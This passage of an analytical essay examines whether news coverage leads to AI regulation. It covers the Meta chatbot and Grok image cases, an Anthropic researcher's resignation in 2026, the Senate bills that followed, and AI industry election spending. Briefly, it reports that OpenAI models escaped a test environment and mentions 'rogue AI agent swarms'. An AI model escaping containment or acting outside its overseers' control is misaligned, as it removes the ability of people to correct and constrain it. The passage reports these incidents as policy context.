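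A group of facilities that would have committed 1,000 violations committed about 1,011, a small increase. Penalties rose much more, which suggests that the violations became more serious. Newspapers may do little to prevent minor breaches but more to prevent those serious enough for front-page coverage.

Newspapers often close in declining towns, where companies might be cutting corners anyway, but Heese and colleagues found that neither local economic conditions, local fraud levels, nor the condition of the companies explained the result. The true effect could be larger than they measured, because they could count only the violations that came to light, and some that a local reporter would have exposed presumably never did.

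Both studies give encouraging results for press scrutiny, but neither tested it without regulation. In the American study, every violation broke an existing rule, and officials imposed every penalty. Factory managers probably fear local coverage mainly because an inspector might read it. Factories in a town that has lost its newspaper still have rules to follow but face less press scrutiny. Frontier AI developers are in nearly the opposite position, with intense national scrutiny but few specific rules to break. The results are a reason to expect critical coverage to make AI laws work better once they exist, but they give much less reason to expect that it can replace them.

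## When does news coverage lead to regulation?

Press scrutiny seems to work best where companies already have rules to break, so it matters whether coverage can also help create those rules. The usual account has four steps. Coverage draws attention to a problem, politicians see a reward for acting on it, someone has a proposal ready, and a legislature or regulator makes it binding. The process can stop at any step. If each step succeeded half the time, only one story in sixteen would lead to a rule.

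A story's effect on regulation is also easy to overestimate. Coverage and regulation may both be reactions to the same event, and a politician who has wanted a law for years has good reason to cite a recent story in support of it.

### Research on each step

In the 1980s David Protess and colleagues at Northwestern University persuaded journalists to tell them about investigations before they came out, so that the researchers could question people before and after. In a study published in 1983, Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues randomly assigned Chicago residents to watch either an NBC report on fraud in home health care or a different programme. Those who watched the report came to see the problem as more important, and so did the policymakers the researchers interviewed. The policy response, which included hearings, resulted from the journalists' work with Senate subcommittee staff before the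 broadcast, not from public opinion.

*The Journalism of Outrage* (Protess and colleagues, 1991) compared six investigations and found that officials could act without waiting for the public, sometimes because they had helped with the story. The popular account, in which reporters alarm the public and the public demands reform, often did not fit. The book also distinguished hearings and inquiries from changes to laws, regulations or budgets. A politician can announce a hearing within hours, but a law needs many other people to agree. A 2006 review of studies from several countries, by the political scientists Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst, similarly concluded that the media influence symbolic acts, such as questions in parliament, more than legislation.

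Economists have found better ways to separate the effect of news from the effect of events. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other major news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't change how much help disaster victims need, so the likeliest explanation is that coverage itself influenced the decision.

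James Snyder and Strömberg (2010) compared congressional districts by how closely their boundaries matched newspapers' sales areas. Where the match was poor, local papers wrote less about the district's representative, and voters knew less about them. These representatives appeared as witnesses at hearings less often and voted with their party more. This supports the idea that politicians work harder for voters who will hear about it. However, sending relief or appearing at a hearing is much easier than passing a law against an industry's wishes.

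The political scientist John Kingdon described how specialists, officials and campaigners work on their favourite solutions for years while they wait for a problem and a political moment to attach them to. A crisis therefore tends to produce laws that somebody had already written.

Businesses usually have more influence over regulation when the public pays little attention. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow this subject, and managers mostly got the rules they wanted because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise. Culpepper argues that business loses this advantage when voters care about an issue, as they often do about executive pay. Politicians then have votes to win or lose, and managers' technical knowledge counts for less.

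His argument implies that publicity should hurt AI companies in Washington, but whether it does depends on what they want there. Blocking a federal law takes much less support than passing one, so publicity is more dangerous to a company that needs Congress to act than to one that is happy with the present rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Publicity helped defeat the provision, which much of the industry wanted, but it did not lead to a federal AI law.

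### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published an investigation based on more than 200 pages of internal Meta rules for what its chatbots could say. The document permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The company therefore changed the rule before most people, including legislators, had heard of it.

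Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, announced an investigation the next day and demanded documents from Meta. On 25 August, the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of 44 US states and territories wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning them not to harm children. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions. The commission was using its power to gather information for a study, and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

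The evidence that the Reuters report led to Hawley's investigation is strong. He opened it within a day, and his letter was about the document itself. The attorneys general also cited Meta's rules. The evidence is weaker for the trade commission, whose orders covered many companies and a wider subject. Parents had been suing Character.AI, another chatbot company, since 2024, and in late August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI. The commission might well have opened its study that autumn without the Reuters report.

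An inquiry that begins soon after news coverage may not be a response to it. Four days after the report, the Texas attorney general announced an inquiry into Meta and Character.AI, but it was about chatbots that presented themselves as mental health tools.

California was the first to pass a law addressing the concern. On 13 October Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies to take precautions with companion chatbots, such as having a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, had introduced the bill in January, and the state senate had passed it in June, so the Reuters report can't have prompted it, though it may have made the bill harder to oppose. On the same day Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept children from using many companion chatbots.

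In Congress, Hawley held a hearing in September at which bereaved parents testified. In October he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. This part of the federal response probably owes the most to Reuters, because Hawley started on the subject with the document it reported on, but it also needed the most other people to agree. Eleven months later, campaigners were still urging the Senate to consider more safety rules for children's chatbots.

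### Sexualised images from Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them wearing bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so reporters could see what was happening without a leaked document, and coverage spread quickly in early January.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
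| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act |
| 13 January | US Senate | Passed a bill letting victims sue |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act |

On 9 January, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which critics called a way of selling the abuse. On 14 January, it said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including paying subscribers.

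People everywhere could see the same images and much the same coverage, so differences in how countries responded probably have other causes. Authorities that already had legal powers acted within weeks. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and the European Commission up to 6%, and neither had to wait for new legislation. The British government also promised on 12 January to bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had passed the year before. The countries' politics also differ, but existing powers seem to explain most of the speed.

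The American bill also predated the Grok scandal. The Senate had passed an earlier version in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes the bill, sponsored by Richard Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, as giving victims of sexually explicit digital forgeries the right to sue people who knowingly make or distribute them. In August 2026, seven months after the Senate passed the new version, Steptoe still listed no further progress. The scandal probably led the Senate to vote sooner without getting the bill any further than before.

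It is hard to say how much of the regulators' work depended on the press. Victims and child protection groups would have complained to Ofcom anyway, and such serious abuse would probably have led to an investigation. News coverage more plausibly affected how quickly the regulators acted, and how quickly X did, since it had advertisers and app stores to worry about. Some proposals came much later, such as a bill that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, announced in July 2026. It would stop federal agencies from buying AI systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Sen. Warner's office (2026) presented the bill as part of a larger package on AI, and nothing suggests that it depended on new coverage.

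### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

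His post on X had more than 115 million views by the next day (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). X counts views, not people, so the audience was smaller, but few statements about AI policy have spread so far.

Coxon's news was about what AI researchers believe. He did not reveal a secret document or accuse Anthropic of a particular breach. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months,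 and without their support it would have been easier to dismiss him as one disaffected employee.

Within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a select committee, which is a temporary committee on one subject. According to Solender, some members disliked that idea because it might take work away from existing committees, but one senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported it because the new panel could "do that work for me".

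Industry leaders joined in on 12 September, when Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and Sam Altman agreed. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The next day, Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry to ask for regulation this way (quoted in Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

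Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Donald Trump calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. It also quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, saying of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Johnson argued that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Under Culpepper's theory, politicians should turn against business when the public is paying attention. But in this case, some of the leading companies were asking for regulation, and the politicians who controlled the agenda refused it.

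### What became of the Senate bills

Senators linked at least six proposals to the alarm that September.

| Proposal | Senators behind it | Main provision | Where it stood before 8 September | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) | Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI | Almost a year old | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote |
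| Secure A.I. Development Act (S.5061) | Warner | Government testing of frontier models before release | Introduced in summer 2026 | No reported vote |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner | AI safety and security | A 2026 bill | Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Announced on 3 September | No reported vote |
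| Shutdown bill | John Kennedy | Developers must build in a way to turn systems off | Not yet introduced | Planned for 16 September; no reported vote |
| Draft by Senate negotiators | John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, with Cruz | Duty to take reasonable precautions | In negotiation | Talks stalled |

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills as still waiting in committee while members discuss their plans for the new Congress that meets in January. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

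The negotiators' draft seemed to have the best chance, because Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, was the majority leader and Cruz, of Texas, chaired the committee responsible. Klobuchar is a Democrat from Minnesota. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), another copy of the Reuters report, says the negotiators were considering a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block unsafe models and that the law would override state AI laws.

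News outlets reported progress on this draft before the senators had released it. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were divided over how far to go. On 12 September, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Cruz was already co-sponsoring a new bill, and credited Coxon with achieving what a decade of hearings had not. On 15 September, Roll Call reported that the senators had not yet released any text.

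*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September Congress had almost no chance of passing anything before the November elections. At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Whether a federal law should override state laws was one of the hardest questions. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding them if the federal standard was too weak, as did many of the campaigners who most wanted a federal law. Even a legislator who is frightened of AI can sensibly prefer no federal law if they think California's law is better than anything Congress will pass. Coverage of the danger doesn't settle this disagreement and may harden it, because it makes the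 outcome matter more to both sides.

Warner instead asked the Senate on 29 September to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which avoids debate but fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. Publicity can make unanimous consent less useful, because the procedure works only for bills that no senator minds enough to block.

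Warner's S.5061 was more detailed. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would require developers to give the National Security Agency their frontier models at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The official text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) confirms that the bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board.

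The Sanders bill went furthest. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a new cabinet-level agency. According to his office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's very broad definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say that models already on sale do this. A bill like that can draw attention to an issue, but it was never likely to get the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the Senate.

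### What would have happened without Coxon?

Most of the proposals were older than his post. Hawley and Blumenthal had planned to introduce theirs on 29 September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025). The negotiators' draft built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress. Sanders announced his proposed ban on the day OpenAI released its Astra model, five days before Coxon resigned, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sen. Sanders's office (2026) had prepared a draft bill in March that quoted calls for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

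The House of Representatives also had proposals waiting. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had been working on a general law for frontier AI. The text, which Rep. Trahan's office published as *The Great American AI Act* (2026), dates from 2 June. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown under the bill, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office.

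That bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment (Rep. Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It is therefore at least as good an example of a company's own disclosure prompting legislation as of Coxon's resignation doing so.

When Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on 15 September, they wrote that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The quoted parts of their letter don't mention resignations. But most of those incidents came to light in July, and the two legislators didn't write until a week after Coxon's post, so he probably affected the timing of their demand more than its content.

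Coxon's clearest effect was on the immediate reaction, since many members of Congress were responding to his post or his colleagues' replies. He may also have influenced Amodei's call for a slowdown four days later, but Astra's release and the summer's break-ins had given Amodei other reasons. If Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, the Senate would probably have considered almost the same bills in September and passed the same number of them.

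*The Washington Post* has reported that campaigners had been lobbying for years before the resignation. Public documents show some of their work. In July, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) backed the Lieu and Moran bill in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* (MacKenzie). On 16 September, it joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards, independent testing, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). The letter cites "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and "multiple whistleblower accounts".

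Organisations as different as these rarely agree on a set of demands in eight days unless they have talked before. Their preparation counts against the story that one brave employee got Congress's attention alone, but the resignation may still have mattered. This pattern fits Kingdon's account, in which campaigners write proposals in quiet years and use an unexpected event to get a hearing for them.

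### Was the warning a publicity effort?

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", anticipating the charge of "fear-based marketing" that Altman had made against Anthropic. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) made a related charge in April, that companies can propose sweeping policies that are unlikely to be adopted and "still claim they warned Washington". Congress's failure to act in September lends this charge some support.

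Coxon is a poor target for the charge that AI warnings are hype meant to raise companies' valuations. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up that equity makes his sincerity more credible. He still held equity in OpenAI and could profit if people believed AI was powerful, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with human lives was unlikely to raise its value.

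The same evidence doesn't apply to his former colleagues, who kept their jobs, and it doesn't show that Anthropic disliked the attention. A company might benefit from a sincere warning it had no part in, although it is hard to see what Anthropic gained from a researcher accusing it of recklessness weeks before it published its prospectus.

The money Coxon gave up is a reason to believe that researchers hold these fears, but he could be wrong about the end of the decade no matter how much he gave up. Legislators need other evidence about whether the fears are justified. A ranking member, the senior Democrat on a House committee, told Solender that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

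### The New York City Council

The New York City Council moved faster than Congress to question the companies. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had already agreed to send representatives, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not answered its requests.

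The council was considering several bills. One, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties the city recovered from AI companies. Others would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances and require outsiders to validate certain systems before anyone deployed them in the city.

Coxon's part in this is easier to establish than his part in the Senate bills, because Menin invited him by name. But Protess and colleagues found that politicians could produce responses like hearings quickly, and a city has limited power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models. The whistleblower bill may be the most useful of the three, since it would make it safer for the next employee to speak and would give reporters more information.

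### When heavy coverage produced no law

Reporters had covered AI heavily before 2023, but Congress had passed no general law on it. That year, after ChatGPT's success, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums". More than 60 senators attended the first, on 13 September, along with Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg and other executives. When Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, everyone in the room reportedly raised a hand.

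The forums attracted great public interest, but the senators held them in private, where Culpepper thinks business does best. More importantly, there was no bill, so everyone could support regulation without saying which kind. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a "roadmap" that recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research and left most of the legislation to committees, but no general AI law followed.

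California's SB 1047 failed for nearly the opposite reason. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had written a detailed bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down, and the state could have sued developers whose models caused serious harm. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it regulated models by size even when their uses were harmless, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

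OpenAI, Google, Meta and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, and national news outlets covered opponents' arguments as much as supporters'. The bill was already written and widely covered, but the decision to sign or veto it rested with Governor Gavin Newsom, whose state depends on taxes from the industry and whose party was split on the bill.

In the Meta and Grok cases, by contrast, reporters described particular conduct and identifiable victims. Nobody wanted to defend sexual conversations with children, and the companies could stop them without giving up a product. Several authorities could already investigate without new legislation and needed only a reason to start. Coxon warned about harm that had not happened, from systems the companies had not yet built. Preventing it might require delaying extremely valuable products, and no American agency had clear authority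 to order a delay.

Lawmakers can still regulate a vague danger, as California did after Newsom's veto. Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on frontier AI, and they published their report in June 2025. Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which relied more on disclosure and less on liability. Anthropic supported it, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. By autumn 2026, New York and Illinois also had frontier AI safety laws, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Sen. Wiener's office.

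In December 2024, SB 1047 looked like a case of heavy coverage and no law. After three months, it is just as early to judge Coxon's effect on Congress. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner told the Associated Press that September. This one might contribute to a federal law in 2027, but by then other incidents and an election will have made its effect even harder to isolate.

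## Does a good reputation buy influence over policy?

Journalists can put AI on a legislature's agenda, but they don't decide what the law says. A developer that wants to influence the law can try to become an expert whom officials trust, win over the public so that politicians expect to gain votes by siding with it, or spend money on lobbying and elections. In 2026, AI investors and executives spent more on lobbying and elections than the industry ever had, just as voters were turning against data centres. The year is a useful but imperfect test of whether money can substitute for a good reputation.

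### Expertise and access

Few legislators employ anyone who can evaluate a frontier model, so they ask the developers. In June 2026, Sam Altman met White House officials and lawmakers of both parties to discuss safety policy and cybersecurity. *The Great A.I. PAC Crackup* (Krietzberg, 2026) described the subtext of the meetings as "persuading Washington not to strangle his company in red tape".

Altman's welcome in Washington doesn't seem to depend on mutual respect. In 2016 he wrote that Donald Trump was "irresponsible in the way dictators are" (Claypool 2026, *Don't Trust Trump?*), but in December 2024 he gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Officials need to know what a leading developer's models can do, whatever they think of the person in charge.

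Economists and political scientists have studied access to politicians in other industries. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that American lobbyists often switch to different issues when a politician they know changes committees, so clients seem to pay for connections as well as knowledge. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who were political donors. It told only a random selection of the offices about the donations. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available.

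Donations therefore help people get a hearing, though the experiment didn't measure whether officials then did what the donors wanted. Altman can get a hearing without donating. The donors behind the AI election groups wanted more sympathetic members in Congress, which is harder to get than a hearing.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks dominated AI-related election spending in 2026. Leading the Future, which AI investors and executives launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Public First, founded in response, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

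Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, compiles the filings in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
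| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Main named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Six Anthropic employees, $3.2 million |
| Affiliated nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife supplied 93% of the money that Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed. OpenAI itself is not among the main donors. The Anthropic employees include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024.

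The filings leave out a lot because the affiliated nonprofits don't have to name their donors. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), which is far more than the super PACs have reported. Public First Action said in June that it had raised over $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so unnamed donors gave most of the rest. The nonprofit also passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC backing Bores (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), which probably explains how Public First spent so much more than it seems to have raised.

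Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July, bringing its total to $40 million, nearly twice what the company spent on television advertising in the first 110 days of the year. Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence an election, a restriction its February announcement hadn't mentioned. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* had already corrected the widespread belief that the first gift was campaign money. The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because a nonprofit that gets $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* fairly argues that groups demanding openness from AI companies should be more open about their own finances.

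Other companies mostly kept their money in reserve. Meta's groups had spent $1.9 million by June, largely on state races in Texas and Illinois, while two more Meta committees held $45 million and $20 million unspent, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. A legislator who knows about that $65 million may behave differently even if the committees never spend it.

### The Manhattan primary

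Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, Leading the Future made him its first big target.

The network's ads attacked Alex Bores over immigration. He had worked for Palantir, a data-analysis company that had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) quotes an ad by Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, which accused him of "building and selling the tech for ICE". Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir over its work with the agency. His lawyers demanded that Think Big withdraw the ad, and it refused.

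The accusation was strange coming from this source, because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had donated to the same network, Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for the network, answered that Lonsdale had given only to its Republican arm.

The Texas Tribune (2026) found that Leading the Future also ran ads in Texas that didn't mention AI. Strategists choose messages that move voters, so they evidently didn't expect the AI industry's support for a candidate to win votes.

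Bores's supporters talked about the donors instead. Fortune (2026) reports that three of the five commercials during a break in a televised debate were about him. One featured a robotic voice calling itself "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors". A progressive group that also opposed Leading the Future planned to talk about the donors in other races too. One of its organisers told The American Prospect that the aim was to turn the industry's spending "from an asset to a liability".

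On 23 June Micah Lasher won the primary with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million spent for Bores by all the groups that favour AI safety and $8 million spent against him by Leading the Future. Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". He also supported AI regulation, having co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and wanted a moratorium on new data centres.

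The result doesn't show that the attacks worked. Forecasters expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a nonprofit that campaigned for AI safety laws, argues that the attacks backfired. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin is an ally of Bores, and $19 million of advertising supporting Bores must have helped too. But Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's defeat in its statement after the vote.

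Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, suggested to Rogelberg that the spending was partly meant to influence other politicians. On this view, Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that writing an AI law without the industry's input would draw a well-funded attack, and Public First wanted them to know that they would get help. If the threat worked, the evidence would be bills that nobody introduced, which outsiders can't count. The visible cases suggest it didn't. On the same day as the Manhattan primary, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race after campaigning against AI super PACs.

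### The November results

After Manhattan, both networks became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge analysed federal filings for The Intercept and found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge's sources think the groups had realised how unpopular the industry was. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

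The most that AI super PACs spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

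The groups can still quote high success rates if they count easy races. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency industry super PACs that claimed to have backed the winner in 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the safe seats from the rest. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing a certain winner may earn a donor some gratitude, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress.

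The defeats are almost as hard to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whether or not AI investors backed them, and the Republicans Public First backed also did badly. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising change almost nobody's choice of candidate in an American general election, where most voters follow their party. Voters are easier to persuade in primaries, so the networks' early spending looks more sensible than their later spending, at least as a way of winning seats.

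Money seems to work best as a substitute for a good reputation when voters aren't thinking about who is paying. In a survey by Blue Rose Research that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A super PAC could therefore attack a candidate over immigration without most voters asking what the donors wanted. Once a campaign tells voters who the donors are, which is easier when the sums are large, the donors' reputation matters again.

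### What OpenAI said in public and asked for in private

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A month later Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. He had used freedom of information requests to obtain the company's correspondence with the European Commission. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI had argued that officials should not treat general-purpose systems such as its language model GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way.

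OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments, and that the draft had changed a great deal since. Its two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since Altman wanted licences for models much more powerful than GPT-3. Google and Microsoft had lobbied along the same lines, so OpenAI wasn't solely responsible for the result. But the public heard OpenAI's general appeal for regulation without the particular objections, which only officials heard.

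In California, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should set such rules. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that a bill had been proposed.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed the narrower SB 53. Kwon said the company didn't oppose it and had only sent "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder. *The Verge*'s *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* says the company publicly fought the bill. In August 2025 OpenAI had written to Newsom proposing that a developer count as complying with California's rules if it signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or followed the EU's code of practice. The proposal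 didn't oppose having standards, but it would have let OpenAI replace much of a binding state law with commitments it had chosen to make, so campaigners had reason to see it as an attack on the bill.

By April 2026 OpenAI was proposing a far larger role for government, which Altman compared to the New Deal. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* argues that OpenAI designed them to appeal to the party likely to win the midterms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also one of the largest donors to the network that wanted to override state AI laws. He gave his own money, but legislators trying to work out what OpenAI really wants should still take those donations into account.

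### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

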